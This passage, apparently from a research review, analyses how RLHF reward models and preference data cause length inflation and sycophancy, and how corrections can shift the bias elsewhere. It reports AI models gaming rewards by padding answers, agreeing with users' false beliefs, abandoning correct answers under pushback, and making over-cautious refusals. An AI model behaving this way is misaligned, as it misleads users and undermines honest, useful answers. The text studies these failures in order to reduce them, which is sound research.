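| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

None of the eight successful runs that changed PPO brought answers back to the starting policy's length, and none beat standard PPO in quality. One of the eight runs that changed the reward model did both. On Stack, training with the length-balanced reward model led to answers of 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting policy's, and they won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO's answers.

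Balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Balancing also reduced accuracy. The balanced WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

### The "easy examples" account

To find out why a reward model trained on balanced data still prefers long answers, Singhal and colleagues examined individual preference pairs. They trained each reward model for five epochs (passes through the data) and, for each pair, averaged the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score over the last four epochs. They call this average the model's confidence in the pair, and it is negative if the model scores the rejected answer higher on average.

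The reward models had close to zero confidence on most pairs, so they had learned little from them. On the pairs they scored strongly, they mostly favored the longer answer. The answer labeled as preferred was usually longer when a model was confidently right and shorter when it was confidently wrong. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, has too much influence on training.

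This pattern would appear even if easy pairs had not caused the bias, because a reward model that favours length for any reason will give its strongest scores to pairs that differ in length. Training on only the low-confidence pairs is a more direct test, since it should remove most of the bias if a few easy pairs caused it. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

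### Are reward models the main source?

Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the dominant source of length inflation. The best evidence is the runs in which the same PPO procedure did not lengthen answers. One was the length-balanced Stack run. In another, described briefly in the appendix, they trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data. It scored shorter answers slightly higher (the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3), and PPO against it did not make answers longer. On Eisenstein and colleagues' factuality task, RLHF shortened the summaries. PPO by itself therefore doesn't push every policy towards long answers.

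DPO, which uses neither PPO nor a separate reward model, also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. So the preference data can lengthen answers without PPO, though in two of the three cases the increase was much smaller than with PPO.

The word "dominant" is harder to defend. On WebGPT, the changes to PPO removed 78–85% of the added length, whereas the successful changes to the reward model removed about 70%. The log-odds formula shows how this can happen even if the reward model causes the inflation. Tripling the KL penalty cuts the shift δ/β to a third but can't reverse it, while changing the reward model can make δ, the bonus for length, negative. The reward model therefore determines whether answers grow or shrink, and the training settings help determine by how much. The RLCD results don't fit this explanation well,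 because answers were slightly longer with the triple penalty than without it.

Chance could explain such exceptions. Singhal and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used, and each result appears to come from one training run. They tested significance by resampling the prompts, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. A PPO run took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs, so repeating the key runs a few times would have been feasible.

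For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained the same starting policy separately against the standard reward model, up to three reward models trained on altered data, and the length formula. They didn't swap in a reward model with another seed or another base model. They trained larger reward models based on Llama 2 13B but measured only their accuracy, which improved slightly, and didn't train policies against them. The experiments therefore trace the length bonus to reward models trained on these data, but don't show whether it is an artifact of one model or a bias that any reward model would learn from the same pairs. The longer answer is preferred in 56–63% of pairs, which suggests the second.

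### Other policies and other corrections

Bu, Huo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on WebGPT data with another 7B model, Vicuna. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), they trained the same starting policy separately against four reward models and compared the resulting policies at the same training step. The four were an ordinary reward model, a length-balanced one, ODIN, and their own method, ALBM. ODIN has separate output layers for quality and length and uses only the quality score. ALBM also separates the two scores, but adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt, because some questions call for longer answers.

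| Reward model | Correlation with length | Average tokens | Wins / losses against the ordinary reward's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 198 | 16% / 50% |
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced | −0.11 | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | −0.02 | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Most of the extra length disappeared under ODIN and all of it under the balanced reward model, so the reward was again the main cause. The three corrected reward models all had reward-length correlations near zero on the preference data, yet the average answer lengths of their policies differed by up to 103 tokens. A correlation measured on existing answers is therefore a poor predictor of what a policy will do. Balancing also made the answers worse, as judged by GPT-4o. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found no length inflation in some combinations of model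 and dataset.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026), supervised fine-tuning raised the average output length of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 1,385 to 2,061, probably counted in characters. After PPO against a reward model with a strong bias toward long answers, the average was 2,048. In this case, the length came from the policy PPO started from, and the reward model's bias did not add to it.

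Their correction uses counterfactual pairs. If the reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, GPT-4o-mini shortens A to B's length while keeping its content. If the reward model now prefers B, the original preference probably depended on length, and the pair of B and the shortened A is added to the training data with B marked as preferred. This happened in 47% of about 50,000 pairs. They had chosen only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so the figure doesn't apply to preference data in general. PPO against the retrained reward model cut the average length to 1,118 and raised the length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat from 19% to 37%. The raw win rate rose less, from 28% to 33%. The reward models were weak, with average accuracy on RewardBench close to chance before and after the correction.

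*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measures the shape of the length bonus by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the score rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and more slowly between 100 and 200, with no clear trend beyond that. If other reward models behave the same way, a policy that starts with short answers would gain more from extra tokens than one that starts with long answers. The same reward model could therefore lengthen one policy's answers and hardly affect another's.

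Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to score answers in a way uncorrelated with the small network's prediction. The original reward model picked the human-preferred answer 80% of the time when it was the longer one and 59% of the time when it was the shorter one. After the correction, the figures were 71% and 67%. With best-of-8 sampling from a Qwen2.5 7B policy, the average chosen answer shrank from 170 to 146 tokens, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 70.3% to 72.8%. They acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers in some cases, so removing every link between length and reward may overcorrect.

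Length inflation also affects newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers and also lengthened those of the smaller Qwen3-4B. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Both models were trained with the Skywork reward model built on Llama 8B. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model penalizes long solutions to mathematics problems, but that penalty evidently doesn't prevent inflation in conversation.

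Answers can also grow longer when the reward comes from automatic checks instead of a learned reward model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists both reward models and the bias in GRPO's loss function as plausible causes of wordy code, but notes that neither of the studies behind these explanations measured code quality. Answers can also lengthen on some problems and shorten on others within the same run. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on mathematics. Its answers grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens on MATH-500 but shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

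### Penalizing length

Subtracting a penalty for every token, which seems the simplest remedy, can reward answers for being short regardless of their quality. If two worthless answers both score 0 before the penalty and one is 100 tokens shorter, the shorter one gets the higher total, so GRPO reinforces it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports this problem at every penalty strength tested, with answers becoming much shorter and the task reward falling.

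Its alternative multiplies the reward, which in this method lies between 0 and 1, by a factor that falls with length:

new reward = reward / (1 + α · length / average length of the group)

With α = 0.33, an answer that scores 0.9 gets 0.68 if its length is average and 0.54 if it is twice as long. A worthless answer gets 0 at any length, so the policy can't gain by writing short bad answers.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested what a length penalty changes besides length. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran four seeds for each of three values of λ and measured several behaviours.

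| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. On open-ended questions, however, the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty did not increase errors or confidence, so the penalty caused both increases.

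Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Removing one bias from a reward leaves the others in place, and the policy may exploit one of them instead. They think the policy here moved towards confident wording. A length penalty discourages phrases that express doubt because they make answers longer, and Fein and colleagues found that this reward model already gives lower scores to answers with such phrases.

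The data support part of this account. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one, but 15 points of that 19-point increase come from the fall in accuracy and only 4 from the rise in confidence. The penalty may have damaged the policy's ability to answer open questions. GRPO compared only four answers per prompt in these runs, so when all four scored about the same, the penalty determined which one GRPO reinforced. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy came to rely more on confident wording to earn reward. The fall in accuracy also varied between seeds, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

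An earlier case supports the idea that the remaining problems can move elsewhere. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the length penalty from Singhal and colleagues with PPO on newer models, including Llama 3 8B. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalized policies still declined in quality late in training, and the remaining failures were over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not count them to see whether the penalty had made them more common.

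Corrections to the reward model can mislead in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method that Huang, Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, which estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N and RLHF compare only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On mathematics problems, the corrected models instead favoured longer answers.

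### Swaps that track one behaviour

Substitution is a problem for a reward swap that measures only length. The invented example below divides a policy's answers by length and by whether they hedge, and assumes hedged answers are more often long. The first column gives the starting policy, and the others give the best policy under three different rewards, each with one preference worth β points.

| Kind of answer | Start | Reward favours long answers | Reward favours short answers | Reward favours confident answers |
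|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 30% | 44% | 16% | 15% |
| Long, confident | 20% | 29% | 11% | 27% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 22% | 58% | 54% |
| **All long answers** | 50% | 73% | 27% | 42% |
| **All hedged answers** | 40% | 49% | 31% | 20% |

Suppose an experimenter swaps the first reward for the second. Long answers fall from 73% to 27%, and the experimenter correctly concludes that the first reward caused the extra length. But hedged answers also fall, from 49% to 31%, although neither reward scores hedging. An experimenter who counts only tokens would recommend the second reward without noticing that it produces a less cautious policy.

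The reward in the last column ignores length, yet long answers fall below their starting share because confident answers tend to be short. An experimenter who saw answers shrink under this reward might make a second mistake and conclude that it penalizes length. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in length would show that it doesn't.

Lamparth and colleagues found a link between length and siding with the user in real answers. They examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Shortening a policy's answers could therefore also change how often it takes the user's side, although flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

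Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the experimenter knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof pairs the same reward model, correction and benchmark answers with four different starting policies. The benchmark scores are identical in all four cases, but training leads to different outcomes. Measuring the trained policies' own answers does distinguish these outcomes, but only for the behaviours the experimenter has chosen to track. The team surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported in enough detail to show that it had removed a bias without moving it.

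They recommend training or selecting answers with both the original and the corrected reward, for at least two starting policies, and reporting length, confidence, flattery and correctness each time. Following these recommendations would improve any reward-swap experiment. Bu and colleagues' four-way comparison, for example, reports length and overall quality but not confidence, so it can't show whether the policies that gave shorter answers also became more confident.

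## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because users are often right, so it isn't enough to count how often a model agrees with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where an answer endorses a claim it should have corrected or lets it pass. Other researchers count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or measure how much more warmly it comments on a poem when the user claims to have written it. A model can do one of these things without doing the others, which partly explains why researchers disagree about the cause. Some trace sycophancy to the reward, and others find most of it in models before any preference training.

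### What labelers preferred

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four forms of sycophancy:

- Feedback: comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematics solution become more positive when the user likes it or wrote it, and more negative when the user dislikes it.
- "Are you sure?": the assistant abandons a correct answer after the user doubts it.
- Answer: accuracy changes when the user tentatively suggests an answer.
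- Mimicry: the assistant repeats a user's mistake, such as a poem credited to the wrong poet, although it can name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants showed these behaviours to some degree. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

Developers had fine-tuned all five with human feedback, so the team examined which features of an answer such feedback favours. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A Bradley-Terry model that scored each answer by a weighted sum of these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's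 chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the most influential, and labelers also favoured truthful answers.

A six-point preference is small, but optimization can enlarge it. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24. Dividing that by β = 0.04, the setting Singhal and colleagues used, gives a log-odds shift of 6, enough to raise a behaviour from 30% of answers to over 99% at the ideal optimum. Real training stops far short of that optimum.

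Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether labelers also favour agreement when the user is wrong. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets sided with the user and, separately, to judge whether the user's claim was valid.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
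| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In the Anthropic data, the gap between the first and last columns was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena the order reversed, with 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general preference for flattery among labelers is too simple an explanation. They add that a reward model could still learn to reward agreement in general if users are mostly right in its training data. They did not train reward models on the three datasets, so the size of this effect is unknown.

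### Swapping the reward without training a policy

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared an answer that argued convincingly for the user's mistake with a truthful one. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

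These figures describe unusually persuasive flattery, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under another reward model. The bare corrections contained no detail, so the 95% partly measures a preference for fuller answers. Crowdworkers without fact-checking tools chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels of the same kind might not help.

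The team also swapped the reward under best-of-N. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They selected among these answers first with the unmodified Claude 2 reward model, and then with the same reward model after adding a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees.

| Form | Best-of-N with the ordinary reward model | Claude 2's reinforcement learning |
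|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Higher than with the prompted reward model | Rises |
| Answer | Falls with N, but stays higher than with the prompted reward model | No rise reported |
| Mimicry | Falls with N, but stays higher than with the prompted reward model | Rises |

The ordinary reward model thus favoured sycophancy more than the other did, but selecting with it still made two of the three forms rarer than in the starting policy. So a reward model can favour a behaviour more than an alternative does without being its source. Mimicry fell under best-of-N but rose in reinforcement learning. The two setups used different starting policies, prompts and optimizers, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the reversal.

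A second test separates the reward model's contribution to sycophancy more clearly from the policy's. The team told the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and had a reward model choose one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer, the figure was about 25%. In those cases the samples evidently contained no truthful answer, so no reward model could have avoided a sycophantic choice. The other 50 percentage points came from the Claude 2 reward model's choices.

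Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contribute to sycophancy. They also argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it during training. This is true only if the policy gives truthful answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Why behaviour follows covariance

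Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far a given reward should move any behaviour. Let g equal 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z, so its average of g is

average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z

where the average runs over the starting policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the starting policy's own average of g gives the exact change:

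change in g = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance over the starting policy's answers, meaning the average of a product minus the product of the averages. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. The constant 1 has no covariance with anything, which leaves

change in g ≈ Cov₀(g, r) / β

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree, m₁ is their average reward, and m₀ is the average reward of the rest. This is the average of g · r, which is p · m₁, minus the product of the averages, which is p · (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

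A reward has little effect on a rare behaviour because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. The factor is also close to zero when a policy nearly always agrees, so a reward that penalizes agreement will barely improve that policy at first.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model may have started with a low rate of sycophancy and changed slowly. Before training, it corrected the planted answer on two of three sampled prompts, and the training loss stayed near zero for the first steps. Three prompts are too few to establish a starting rate.

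The approximation holds only for weak optimization. In an invented example, half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user. Corrections always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 90% of the time and 4 the other 10%. Agreeing answers average only 0.4, so the covariance is negative, and with β at 4 their share falls to about 48%. With β at 1 it rises to 70%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few agreeing answers that score 4. The same reward model can therefore lower sycophancy under a strong KL penalty and raise it under a weak one. A reward swap that compares two runs at different distances from the starting policy could get the sign of the effect wrong.

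Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap, m₁ − m₀, to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits labelers' choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. The gap can therefore be negative even when a majority of labelers prefer agreement on most pairs. For example, if labelers compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction, and choose nine of them 55% of the time each but the tenth only 5% of the time, the log-odds average about −0.11 and the reward favours correction.

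Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A labeler who shares a misconception in the prompt will reward an answer that confirms it. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, had the largest gap for invalid moral claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

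### Testing the formula

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief or challenged an earlier answer. They had a model write 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-N on an SFT policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The answers used to identify those prompts came from a different model, so the test was not circular.

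They also report that a PPO-trained version of the SFT policy was more sycophantic than the SFT policy across all the prompts. The formula doesn't obviously predict this, because the average reward favoured correction on 60–70% of prompts. The reward gaps may have been larger on the remaining prompts, or a few agreeing answers with very high rewards may have dominated. PPO itself may also have contributed. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it involves one policy before and after training, with no second reward model.

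Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and the same average over all other answers. In the invented case above, with β at 1, the penalty is 0.85 points and returns the share of agreeing answers to 50%. The remedy keeps sycophancy at the starting policy's level but does not lower it, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues proved that it changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a policy with it.

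### Forty rubrics and one policy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to a reward swap in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using a language model as the judge, and changed only the judge's written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics without any mention of sycophancy, but some encouraged it anyway. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

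After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained to show the opposites and 37.89% with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the policy trained to show the value was more sycophantic than the one trained to show its opposite. The average gap grew steadily, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

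The reward clearly matters here, since 20 differences in the same direction would hardly arise by chance. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the 20 values from a list of 3,602 because the judge's preferences for them seemed likely to reward sycophancy, so the average overstates the effect of an ordinary rubric. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

The 40 rubrics included many that asked for opposite things, yet inappropriate agreement stayed near 38% on average under both sets, so most of it didn't depend on which rubric the team used. It could come from the starting policy or, since every run used the same judge, from a bias in the judge that the rubrics didn't change. The gap was still widening when training stopped.

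### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

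A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the older signals score agreeable answers 0.5 points below corrections, and the thumbs ratings score them 2 points above. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, corrections lead by 0.25 points. At 20% the two kinds of answer tie, and at 30% agreeable answers lead by 0.25 points. A new signal that is harmless at one weight can therefore make the total reward favor agreement when another change shifts the weights. OpenAI had tested its changes individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

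The episode is evidence about the reward, but it was not a controlled swap, because the same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI also presents its account as an early assessment. Memory can increase sycophancy without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini.

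The update also did well before release in A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on small groups of users. Those tests included thumbs ratings, so users' preference for agreement could raise both the reward and the score meant to check it. Similarly, a held-out reward model misses an error that it shares with the driving one.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

If RLHF were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic just before preference training than just after it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test this on three families of open models that have public checkpoints from each training stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. Questions by Perez and colleagues measure how often it adopts the opinion of a user who has described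 their views, and a score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether it validates people and avoids giving them direct guidance when they ask for personal advice.

| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
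| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine cases, the SFT checkpoint had at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's score. Preference tuning raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average. On ELEPHANT, supervised fine-tuning added 27 to 35 points, and preference tuning added at most 4.

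On the opinion questions, where a model with no tendency to agree would already score 50%, a ratio of scores understates the effect of preference tuning. Tülu 3 went from 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 92.0% after DPO. In log-odds, the scale on which the reward's contribution is additive, DPO added 0.72 and SFT added 0.77. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to each prompt separately, but it suggests that the two stages contributed about equally. SmolLM3 was already at 91.8% before preference tuning, which left little room for an increase.

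The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points during its last stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks replace preference labels. Yang and colleagues did not test why. If the checks don't reward agreement, the training procedure must have strengthened a tendency the policy already had.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. In each final model, they found a direction in the hidden state that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how far each dataset's examples lie along it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. The larger volume is weaker evidence that SFT is the cause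 than it seems, because DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and the preferred answers scored higher in all three families. Yang and colleagues caution that these measurements do not establish causes.

### Influence and firmness

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the usual measure of sycophancy mixes two things. A model changes its answer when the user's suggestion influences it more than the model favoured its own answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues call the model's initial lead the gap, and the amount by which the suggestion reduces it the push:

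gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The answer can change to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong one 20%, a gap of 0.69 in log probability. A user suggests the wrong answer, which shifts the gap by 1 in that answer's favor, and the model changes its answer. After fine-tuning, the model gives the same two answers 90% and 3%, a gap of 3.4. The same suggestion now shifts the gap by 2, but the model keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would suggest that fine-tuning had made the model less sycophantic, even though the user's influence on the log probabilities had doubled.

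Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20. A model can therefore change its answers less often after post-training simply because this lead is larger.

They then compared a suggestion placed before the question with an objection made after the model had answered. When the suggestion came before the question, every pretrained model already responded more to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Across ten such comparisons in each model family and dataset, the pretrained model and its final post-trained version agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim comes from pretraining. However, the effect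 was small in the pretrained models, where mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation. Post-training increased the professor's and the user's influence several times over in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral but left it about the same in the Llama 3.1 family, so the size of the effect depended largely on the training recipe.

When the user instead objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version did at the same level of firmness. The released models gave up even their firmest correct answers 6–52% of the time. When the user also named an alternative, post-trained models gave up 61–100% of their correct answers overall, and most gave up firm answers nearly as readily as weak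 ones. Qwen2.5 was the exception and kept most of its firm answers.

The models already gave way to plain objections after SFT. Tülu 3 did so most at that stage and less after DPO, whereas OLMo 2 did so more with each later stage. The test covers only one follow-up message and single-letter answers, and it excludes the pretrained OLMo 2 because that model stopped replying with a letter in the second turn.

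### DPO on data that looks neutral

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference tuning in the OLMo 3 pipeline made the model much more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint 32% of the time.

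The preference data did not obviously favor giving way to the user, and an audit for flattery would have passed it. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. A language model labeled 5.93% of preferred answers and 6.41% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

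The difference lay in which models had written the answers. In half of the OLMo 3 data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues replaced the two writers with other pairs of models and trained 15 new policies with DPO. The trained policies gave in more often when the writer of the preferred answers did so more often relative to the writer of the rejected ones. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation among the policies.

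DPO's formula provides the link to reward, because training recovers an implicit reward from the pairs. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing an answer and the second's. Training on this reward moves the policy towards the first model and away from the second in every respect, including habits that no example displays.

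Blank and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is "a feature of the method itself", but their experiments better support a narrower claim. DPO on the Qwen pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% when they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred. If DPO pushed towards sycophancy regardless of the labels, that push should appear in both runs. In log-odds, the original labels raised the rate by about 1.4 from its SFT level and the swapped labels lowered it by about 3.1. The average of the two changes is negative, so these runs give no evidence of such a push.

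Tülu 3 provides a second check. Its official DPO stage, which used answers from a mixed pool of models, lowered the rate slightly. When Blank and colleagues kept the SFT checkpoint and the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, the rate more than doubled. Changing the preference pairs is effectively a reward swap, and the direction of the change in behaviour depended on which pairs were used.

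The claim about the method is partly right. Six other algorithms that learn from contrasts between answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase. Training on contrasts thus transfers a difference between two writers to the model, while imitation largely does not. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples from the data had little effect.

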